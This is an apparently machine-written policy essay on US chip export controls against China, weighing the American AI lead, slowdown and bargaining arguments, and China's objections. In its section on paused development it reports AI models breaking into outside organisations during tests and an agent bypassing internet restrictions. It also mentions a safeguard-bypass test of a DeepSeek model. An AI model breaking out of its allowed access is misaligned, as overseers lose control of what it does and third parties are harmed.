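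When Anthropic addresses Washington, it often stresses the American lead over China, an argument that an official with no interest in AI safety could also make. Tarun Chhabra, who leads its national security policy, told a Senate committee in written testimony in December 2025 that American military, economic and scientific leadership might depend on winning at the AI frontier, and that China "meaningfully lags only on compute" (Chhabra, 2025). *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported the company's renewed call for tighter controls in July.

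### How many months the lead is worth

The research institute Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) adds two months to this figure because Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often hold their best models internally for months first, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei also puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. These figures average many skills, and China is closest in programming, which matters most for building further AI.

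Suppose the lead is G months and a slowdown delays some level of capability by D months. If China carries on at its usual speed, the remaining lead is

G − D

and a negative result means that China reaches that level first.

| Estimate of the American lead | Lead in months | After a two-month pause | After a one-year delay | After a two-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, by release dates | 7 | 5 | −5 | −17 |
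| ChinaTalk, allowing for unreleased models | 9 | 7 | −3 | −15 |
| ChinaTalk, if Chinese companies could not learn from American models | 13 to 14 | 11 to 12 | 1 to 2 | −11 to −10 |
| Anthropic's goal for tighter controls | 12 to 24 | 10 to 22 | 0 to 12 | −12 to 0 |

On any of these estimates, the United States could pause for two months and stay ahead. It could also stay ahead under ordinary safety rules, which Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) argues would shorten the lead too little to matter. But even the shorter of Amodei's two delays would be longer than the present lead, and a two-year delay would erase even the largest lead Anthropic hopes for.

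Slowing down uses up the lead more gradually than stopping, but delays the technology by the same amount. At half speed, the leader loses half a month of its lead every month, so a seven-month lead lasts 14 months and the technology is delayed by seven months.

A country that wants a slowdown longer than its lead can speed up again early, let its rival pass, or persuade the rival to slow down too. Speeding up early gives up most of the time meant for safety research. Letting the rival pass puts the most dangerous systems in the hands of a developer that never agreed to be careful. If the rival slows down by the same amount, the gap stays the same and the slowdown can last as long as both sides keep to it. A delay of a year or two therefore requires an agreement with China, even though supporters of the time argument began by trying to outrun China. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's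 AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* (2026) reports that Amodei called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal.

ChinaTalk disagrees that an agreement is necessary. Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones, for example through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the leading American companies have about 16 times the compute of their Chinese rivals. That should give them a 13-month lead, which distillation cuts by about half. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from and would slow down too, so the American lead would shrink by less than the full delay.

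This is a good reason to think that the United States could slow down by several months on its own, but a much weaker one for the longer delays. If Chinese companies lost everything they gain by following, the lead would only just cover a one-year delay, and they would not lose those gains at once, because they could keep learning from existing American models.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much time further controls could gain. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a lead of 13 months, each doubling adds a little over three months. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, or between 3.6 and 7.2 months per doubling. If the rule of November 2026 removed the 24 percent of China's computing power that the Institute for Progress attributes to remote access, and China found no substitute, the American advantage would rise from 16-fold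 to about 21-fold. That is 0.4 of a doubling, or between one and three months. The gain would be larger if Chinese companies at the frontier rent a greater share of their compute than the national average, as they may, but the rule alone would not provide the year that Amodei wants.

### Fewer developers to agree with

A government can more easily get AI companies to slow down together if there are only a few of them and all are subject to its laws. Amodei's September plan expands in stages. Companies first admit outside evaluators, then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and finally democratic governments seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Chip controls support the agreement among democratic countries by keeping most of the companies that could undermine it out of the AI race.

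*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, explained that chips suit this purpose because compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A government can find a large data centre, deny someone its chips and count what is inside, none of which it can easily do with an algorithm. The American controls on China were already an example of such exclusion. The paper also warned that badly designed compute limits could invade privacy and concentrate power.

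Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams to their model of a race to develop AI can make disaster more likely, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Each extra team might cut corners on safety, and the others have to take that into account.

People who think a small group of developers is safer, like those who want the United States to keep its lead, want advanced AI to stay in the United States and allied countries. But a government seeking the largest lead would have companies there move as fast as they can, while one seeking coordination would restrain them and might even prefer fewer of them. The safety argument also doesn't explain why the developers should be American, since a few cautious companies in Beijing would be as easy to coordinate. Anthropic also argues that developers should be in democracies because elected governments should set the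 rules for AI, and authoritarian ones would use it for repression. That is a claim about who should hold power, separate from the claim that a small group is safer.

Chip controls do nothing about competition inside the United States. Freedom Bunker cites Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delays a model for three months may keep its lead over DeepSeek but lose customers to Google. Amodei says some forms of coordination among the companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

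### Keeping dangerous capability from those who would misuse it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares advanced chips to the fissile material in nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They wanted governments to track the chips and stop smugglers from delivering them to rogue states and terrorists, who might use AI to design a pathogen or attack a power grid.

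Their view of China is quite different from the one behind the competition argument. They opposed an American bid for a monopoly on superintelligence because they expected a rival that feared permanent domination to sabotage the project. They thought the threat of sabotage could deter both sides. They also saw China as a possible partner, since it has as much to fear as the United States does from a terrorist with a new pathogen. An argument for denying chips to terrorists therefore does not automatically justify denying them to every company in China.

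In making the safety case for the controls, Anthropic says that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of last year, and that none had disclosed testing whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, which lets users remove any remaining safeguards.

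The compliance rates matter only if the model can supply dangerous information, so this argument gets stronger as Chinese models improve. But a small group that downloads a published model may need only a few chips to run it, far fewer than the roughly 760 H100s at which the November rule begins to apply. So chip controls can reduce this danger mainly by keeping the companies that publish weights from training such capable models. If those companies are about seven months behind, the controls may only delay the danger.

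A delay of months can still be useful if defenders work during it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic says the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Users who install those fixes will be safer when attackers get a similar model. Defending against a biological weapon would take longer, because new vaccines must be tested and manufactured.

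This argument partly overlaps with the military one, since the Chinese state is one of the users Anthropic fears. But Amodei accepts that worries about published weights and missing tests apply to American companies too. In the June essay he called for compulsory outside testing of powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and said the government should be able to block models that fail. These rules would restrict his own company, so his support for them is some evidence that safety is one of his reasons for supporting the chip controls.

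### Something to bargain with

Control of chips could also help bring about the agreement that a long slowdown needs. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China will not sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to win a mutual one. Anthropic is more cautious about deals but also favors negotiating from strength, saying that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed while the United States has a large lead.

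The same chips could help enforce an agreement. Inspectors could count them in declared data centres, and Sastry and his co-authors discussed hardware that would block a risky training run until several parties approved it. A country that makes no chips would have much less to offer or withhold in such a scheme.

However, a threat persuades only if the other side believes it can make the threat go away. If China accepted limits on its training runs and inspections of its data centres, the United States would have to give it something in return, and chips are the obvious choice. The lead reason rules this out, and Amodei (2026) comes close to doing so in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which describes his plan as seeking cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the hotline for AI incidents that the two governments had agreed in September.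 A hotline is useful to both countries and requires little of either, so they could agree on it without trading chips. It is harder to see why China would accept a slowdown of a year or more if the chip controls remained and left it just as far behind at the end.

Some supporters of the controls think Amodei's language makes agreement harder to reach. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with Amodei about export controls but doubted that an aggressively adversarial framing would lead to good outcomes. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader called it unrealistic to expect China to join talks after the September essay had used terms such as "grave danger" and "militarily existential".

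The value of chips as a bargaining tool also depends on how badly China needs them, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But Beijing has held up large imports of Nvidia's H200, and Chinese suppliers are taking over most of their home market. Chinese officials may accept slower AI progress for independence. If so, an offer of chips would win fewer concessions than one would expect from the production figures.

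The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for rare earths, which shows that China will make concessions for relief from US controls, at least when the United States needs something too. But the US government cannot offer the same relief for a safety agreement while the suspension lasts.

### Whether anyone spends a lead on caution

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

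Supporters of the time argument can take this as some confirmation, because Anthropic, a developer with a strong interest in safety, was saying that it could not stop without a lead. But the change also weakened the promise that a lead would be used for safety. Anthropic would decide for itself what counted as a significant lead, and it might never have one because American companies were so closely matched.

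AI companies did pause some work later that year, but only briefly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt in August to some of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its latest models. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, after its models broke into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the company stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

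In September OpenAI went further. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that the company would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that it had also shelved a model, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it.

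These decisions show that companies will accept delay. They are weaker evidence that a lead over China made the companies willing to do so, because both acted after their own systems had misbehaved and might have done the same with a smaller lead. Both also had American competitors close behind, so short pauses did not require a large lead.

Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is better evidence. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use it to improve security and alignment. He also put new frontier releases on hold until Anthropic became better at detecting misuse, and said he would extend the training delay if progress by January was not good enough.

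A six-week delay is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and Amodei called it "very substantial" in such a close race. He needs almost nine such delays to add up to one year. Each delay reduces the overall US lead by less than Anthropic's own, because other companies carry on. Freedom Bunker notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the latest on 18 November.

Anthropic also now keeps a newly trained frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) compares this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require of everyone. The difference suggests that even a willing company will give up much less of its lead on its own than it would if its competitors had to do the same. But the delay may have hurt Anthropic less than it feared. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's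 shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, although one morning's trading is weak evidence about whether the company will lose customers later.

Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue and substantial parts of its commercial lead. To check the company's account, outsiders would need to know what it would otherwise have released and when. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

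The American government has shown less interest in using the lead to slow down. In September, when reporters asked President Trump about calls for a slowdown, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". Congress could still require the waiting period that Amodei proposes. Until it does, the controls protect a national lead, but companies decide whether to use it for caution, and they mostly worry about losing ground to one another.

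## The case that chip controls add to the danger or serve other interests

Some researchers who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI still oppose the chip controls, or at least the way Washington defends them. They think denying China chips alarms its government, gives it reasons to hurry and makes it less willing to talk about safety. Nvidia and David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, have objected that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. Both have also accused Anthropic of spreading exaggerated fears.

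### How protection can look like a threat

In a security dilemma, one country takes a step to protect itself, another sees that step as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less safe even though neither wanted to attack. In the best-known account, published in 1978, the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when countries cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A tank division, for example, could either guard a border or cross it, while a coastal fort worries few neighbours because it cannot move.

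The same AI chips can be used to support a hospital or plan cyberattacks, so neither government can judge the other's intentions by counting chips. An American official may see refusing an export licence as purely defensive, since it harms nobody directly. A Chinese official sees the United States buying the chips it withholds from China and calling for the largest possible lead. China can respond by making its own chips, smuggling American ones or restricting exports that the United States needs, and each response gives Washington a reason to tighten the controls.

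The security dilemma fits much of what has happened since 2022, but some of it has simpler explanations. Chinese companies would have looked for loopholes to make money even if nobody in Beijing felt threatened. The dilemma also assumes that both governments mainly want security. If China's leaders wanted chips in order to take Taiwan by force, American restraint would help them do it.

Taiwan is the most likely place for such a rivalry to turn violent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to lead to war. Chip controls could add to that risk because TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, and China has less to lose from a war that cuts off their best chips if it already cannot buy them. *alesziegler's quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that if the United States restricts a country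 that is at peace, it reduces the reward for staying at peace. But chips are a small part of the trade that China would lose in a war, so this effect is probably modest.

### What a race does to trust

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses similar reasoning to argue against a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. It opposes the proposal for an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, but says that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without joining such a race. It doesn't discuss export controls.

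They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. A nuclear-armed rival would then expect to lose its ability to deter an attack, and might strike the leader's data centres before the system was finished. Technology advancing fast enough to overwhelm every army would also be unusually hard to control. Even if the winner controlled it, the few people in charge could become too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

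The danger of a strike is a problem for anyone who hopes to use an American lead to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival who understood the stakes and could see the project would refrain from attacking only if it thought it could still win the race. But then the race would be close, and the leader would have no time for safety work. A lead large enough to provide that time would also give the rival a reason to attack.

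Both this warning and much of the case for the controls depend on the idea that being first brings a lasting advantage. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions that idea, which it says drives "aggressive export controls". If a rival could catch up a year later, it would have less reason to attack, and the United States would have less reason to deny it chips.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. Each state would rather hold back than race, provided that the other holds back too. With their illustrative numbers, one state's payoffs are as follows. (Their own table matches their description only if the column player's number comes first.)

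| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if

10p > 1 + p

which means that p must be greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing pays more whatever the other side does, so no amount of trust would help.

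Chip controls could lower p. If China concludes that the United States will never give up its lead, it will doubt any American promise to stop. In this example, a fall in trust from 30 to 20 percent would change nothing, but a fall from 15 to 10 percent would change the outcome from restraint to a race. Nobody knows where the real threshold lies or how much the controls have reduced trust.

Controls also change the payoffs differently for each country. Suppose a race against the United States is worth only 0.5 to a China short of chips. China should then hold back if it sees at least a 6 percent chance that the United States will do the same. Suppose also that the United States expects to beat this weaker rival as easily as one that stays out of the race, so that racing is worth 2 to it in either case. The United States should now hold back only if it sees at least a 20 percent chance that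 China will too. Supporters of the controls are right that a weaker competitor has more reason to bargain, but the controls also give the stronger one less reason to do so.

Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples can support an argument for the controls. They imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent risk of something equally bad if it waits, because China might build it instead. That government would build it. If chip controls cut the second risk to 5 percent, waiting would become the safer choice, and the controls would reduce the danger if the government did wait.

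### Whether China is racing at all

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, thinks that Washington has misunderstood China. His chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) criticizes the story that the US and China are in a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article based on a paper he co-wrote, quotes his warning that this fiction could become self-fulfilling. If American officials act as though China were racing, Chinese officials may decide that they have to race.

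Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China's leaders had not made a national priority of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The leaders mostly wanted factories and other businesses to use existing AI, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued that the real race was among American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to resist regulation.

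Chinese plans published since then fit this picture, though not perfectly. Transformer notes that the five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but only as something China will explore ways to develop. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. CSIS considers China's total number of chips less important than whether it can concentrate enough of them. Its paper *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States.

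By March 2026 China had lived with the controls for more than three years, and it had responded by investing in chips rather than starting a crash programme to build AGI. This is good evidence against the claim that the United States must rush because China is rushing. It also weakens the claim that the controls feed a race, although critics of the controls can fairly answer that they are warning about the future.

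The controls may help explain why China isn't racing. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, giving them more chips could make that bet more attractive.

### A supply chain that outsiders cannot count

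Paul Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that controls meant for a few critical technologies have gradually spread to large parts of the chip industry. Triolo leads technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, which advises companies on dealing with governments, so his clients may benefit from looser trade rules. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that the American approach could trigger a conflict and upend progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

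The Cairo Review traces the controls partly to compute governance, the idea of managing AI by restricting the hardware it needs, and says China gradually became the main target. Safety researchers liked the idea because outsiders can count chips, but counting is easiest while a few companies supply everyone. Nvidia's sales records show roughly how many chips go to each country, and the records of TSMC and the memory makers can confirm the figure. If Huawei designs the chips and Chinese factories make them, the records stay in China.

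Inspectors would still have some information without those records. Katzke and Futerman point out that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which other countries could easily observe. A satellite image can show roughly how much power a site uses, but not exactly which chips it contains or what they are doing. Building locks into the hardware would also require help from Chinese chipmakers, who would have little reason to offer it while the United States was trying to hold them back.

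Controls can also make American chips harder to track by pushing buyers toward smugglers, who try to avoid leaving the invoices that legal sales produce. An opinion piece from the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, describes a network that got Nvidia chips through straw purchasers (buyers who hide the real customer), removed the labels and rebranded the chips under the name of an invented firm. The November 2026 rule may recover some of the lost information by making operators abroad check their customers, but not for chips made in China.

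Some critics also worry about how the controls affect people who work on safety. The researcher Zilan Qian has argued that Americans should not call export controls "AI safety", because doing so hinders safety efforts in China and elsewhere. A Chinese scientist who proposes safety rules can then appear to be helping the United States win. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to Qian, argues that the controls do serve safety and that their supporters only need to explain them better.

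Chip controls may reduce danger and still be a poor way to open a conversation. The evidence that they do harm is thin, however. Transformer reports that a participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that America's AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails, because it opens by declaring a race for global dominance. That is one person's account, and the complaint was about the plan's language, not the chip controls.

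### The charge of self-interest

Nvidia's quarrel with Anthropic became public in the spring of 2025, when Anthropic called for stricter enforcement and mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packed chips alongside live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate "rather than tell tall tales". That June, Jensen Huang said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying anything like that.

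Smuggling has since become harder to dismiss. NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was a major buyer of Nvidia's chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

In October 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to one's own advantage, for example by supporting safety requirements that only large companies can afford to meet. Amodei replied that the California safety law Anthropic had supported spared smaller developers, and that the company was giving up revenue by refusing to serve firms under Chinese control.

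Sacks was complaining about American state laws, and his charge fits the chip controls less well. A licence rule for exports to China imposes no costs on a small American start-up that competes with Anthropic. But it could still help Anthropic by weakening Chinese competitors and leaving more chips for American buyers. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues more broadly that export controls and subsidies boost the dominant AI companies in the name of the national interest.

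Sacks and Huang argued against chip controls on strategic grounds. According to Transformer, Sacks believes it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. A Chinese company that has to use Huawei's chips must adapt its software to them, which makes it less likely to return to Nvidia, and its payments help Huawei develop the next chip. In an interview recorded weeks before he resigned, quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma*, Huang called the restrictions "a mistake". He also appealed to safety, saying that anyone who cared about it had to open dialogues with China.

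All of these speakers have money at stake:

- Nvidia sells the chips. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) puts its revenue from customers based in China at $7.9 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, roughly 8 percent of the total.
- Sacks, according to Transformer, is an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Meta and xAI build models that compete with Anthropic's.
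- Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers and needs huge numbers of chips itself. Its backers include Google and Amazon, which design chips that compete with Nvidia's, but in November 2025 Nvidia also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it.
- Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes and now called Coefficient Giving, funded two research institutes that influenced the Biden administration's chip policy, RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Transformer says that it has close links with Anthropic. The foundation is also Transformer's own main funder.

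These organisations do have links to the government. Tarun Chhabra, now at Anthropic, earlier worked at the Georgetown centre and in the Biden White House. Transformer names him among the people behind the 2022 controls, along with Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. But the first controls came out before Anthropic had released a product, and Matheny was interested in catastrophe even before that. Anthropic's commercial interests cannot explain where the safety concern came from, though they may help explain why the company promotes it now.

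Chip controls put Anthropic at almost no disadvantage and may help it, unlike the compulsory tests of its own models that it also calls for, so its support for the controls is hardly evidence of its motives either way. Nvidia's opposition to the controls matches its own interests just as closely. Its argument about Chinese competitors could still be correct, but it needs support from people who don't sell chips.

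### Nvidia since Huang's resignation

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after reports of two affairs, one with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials have linked to China. Nvidia has since said less about whether the controls are wise and more about complying with them. Its board set up a committee on national security and export controls. Tao and Chi (2026) report in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* that the company's compliance teams will answer directly to the committee.

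Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the end of H200 shipments to China on an earnings call. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts those sales at about 2 percent of the quarter's revenue. On the same call, Harvey Jones, the new chair, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*. He added that the next chief executive would have to handle these changes very carefully.

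Kress also said that the November rule would not reduce Nvidia's total revenue, because other customers were waiting for its chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) contrasts this with a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule might cut data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. If Kress is right, the controls cost Nvidia little at present, which weakens the claim that they are depriving American companies of money for research. It doesn't resolve Huang's longer-term worry that Chinese chipmakers will keep the customers they gain.

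### Whether the controls sped up Chinese independence

China wanted its own chip industry well before the October 2022 controls. The state's main investment vehicle, the Big Fund, dates from 2014. It raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in its second in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in 2024. The second phase was nearly half again as large as the first, and the third was more than two-thirds larger than the second. This faster growth is consistent with a push from the controls, though two intervals are too few to show a trend. The United States was also putting pressure on Chinese technology companies before 2022. It cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and restricted Huawei in May 2019, months before the fund's second phase.

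Market shares are only partial evidence that the controls backfired. TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, and Huang said that Nvidia's share had fallen from 95 percent to zero, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. The Ukrainian-language report also cites a Reuters review of more than 150 Chinese documents, which found over $3 billion worth of plans and facilities that depend on restricted Nvidia chips. Nvidia's share did not stay at zero either, since it made $2.4 billion in licensed sales in the quarter to October.

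A share of the market can rise without any growth in Chinese production. Suppose that Chinese companies supply 20 chips and foreign companies 80, so the Chinese share is 20 percent. If foreign supply falls to 5 and Chinese supply stays the same, the Chinese share becomes

20 ÷ (20 + 5) = 80 percent

although China has not made a single extra chip and has only a quarter as many in total.

Production figures suggest that something like this has at least partly happened. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who favours tight controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300 chips in 2026, or 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the American side's total of about 6.89 million. China has other chipmakers, but Huawei is the largest, so Chinese suppliers seem to be winning most of a market that is very short of chips. Chinese developers notice the shortage. At a debate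 covered by IT Brief New Zealand, a supporter of the controls quoted the head of DeepSeek as saying that the chip bans were the problem and money never had been.

Beijing's own choices make the effect of the controls even harder to isolate. Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*, a Greek report from September 2025, cites the Financial Times as saying that China's internet regulator had ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and others not to buy a chip Nvidia had made for China. Beijing also held up roughly 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. By TPP, these equal about 176,000 B300s, more than the highest estimate of Huawei's output for all of 2026. Beijing turned away this much computing power even though the United States was willing to sell it, so it clearly wants independence badly.

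This is the best evidence that lifting the controls now would not end China's drive to make its own chips, but it doesn't show that the drive would have been as strong without them. The American government reversed itself on the H20 within months, which might lead any customer to look for another supplier. The controls also guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers who cannot buy from Nvidia, but deny those chipmakers the machines and memory they need to serve those customers.

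Measuring the net effect of the controls would require knowing how many chips China would have made and bought if the United States had kept selling freely. Market shares from 2026 cannot show this, because Chinese buyers and chipmakers have been responding to the controls for four years.

Whether delaying China's AI progress is worth pushing it to build its own chip supply depends on when the most dangerous AI arrives. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* asks whether transformative AI will take two to three years or a decade or more. If it is close, a delay now could be worthwhile even if China becomes independent in the 2030s. If it is far off, the delay may end before transformative AI arrives, and China will then have its own supply. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*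 makes the second argument. It cites Zhipu's GLM-5, a model that it says relies entirely on Chinese chips and has similar coding abilities.

### Denying chips while talking

Supporters of the controls say the United States can deny China chips and negotiate with it at the same time. They want to bargain from strength, and they point out that states usually wait for a treaty before they disarm.

The Cold War offers some evidence that rivals can reach arms agreements despite disputes over technology exports. In 1987 the discovery that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold advanced equipment to the Soviet Union caused a scandal in Washington, and the Senate voted to block Toshiba's American sales for at least two years. In December of that year, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev still signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles.

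Chip controls may be harder to separate from AI negotiations than machine-tool controls were from missile talks. The United States could refuse to sell the Soviet Union machine tools and still bargain over missiles, because the treaty didn't require it to supply any. An agreement to limit advanced AI would have to say how much computing power each side may have. China would then ask why it should accept a limit on chips that the United States already refuses to sell it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. If that is right, an offer to lift the controls will be worth less to China as its own industry improves.

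## How excluded states read the controls

Chinese officials have objected to the chip controls in almost the same words since 2022. They say Washington has stretched national security to cover ordinary trade and wants to hold back China as a whole. Chinese views of the danger from AI vary much more, and some prominent Chinese experts fear the same catastrophes as the controls' American supporters do. The five countries that the November 2026 rule singled out have protested less and mostly want to know how they can keep buying chips.

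### China's case in its own documents

On 12 December 2022, two months after the first rule, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The complaint relied partly on two basic duties of every member. A member may tax its exports but generally may not restrict them by other means, including licences, and it may not treat trade with one member worse than trade with another. A licence requirement aimed at China seems to break both duties.

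The same treaty lets a member protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, for example by controlling goods that directly or indirectly supply an army. The United States replied that the WTO could not judge questions of national security. WTO panels had rejected that position three days before China filed, in disputes over American tariffs on steel and aluminium. No panel has ruled on the chip controls, and a ruling would probably have changed little, because the losing side can appeal to a body that has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. The dispute then goes no further.

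The complaint is therefore most useful as a statement of China's position. The Commerce Ministry said at the time that Washington kept stretching the concept of national security too far and abusing export controls, which it called typical trade protectionism.

In October 2023, the day after the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls, Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative. It declares that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It also calls for AI to remain under human control and for testing that matches the level of risk, which a supporter of the safety reason could agree with. But Beijing argues that countries have to govern AI together, and that cutting some off from the hardware makes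 this harder. The initiative commits China to nothing specific, so it is better evidence of how Beijing wants others to see the dispute than of what Beijing would do.

Xi also made the argument directly to President Biden. According to the Chinese account of their meeting in California in November 2023, he said that stifling China's technology amounted to containing its development and depriving its people of their right to develop. In April 2024 he told Biden by phone that China would not "sit back and watch" if this continued. According to the White House, Biden answered that the United States would stop others from using its advanced technology against it, without unduly limiting trade.

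The UN General Assembly declared a right to development in 1986, with only the United States voting against. Invoking it makes a trade dispute about what China's people are owed, and the idea appeals to many poorer countries that have never made chips themselves. But a right to develop doesn't obviously oblige anyone to sell a particular product, and China's AI industry has kept growing without the best American chips.

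### Why a broad ban looks like containment

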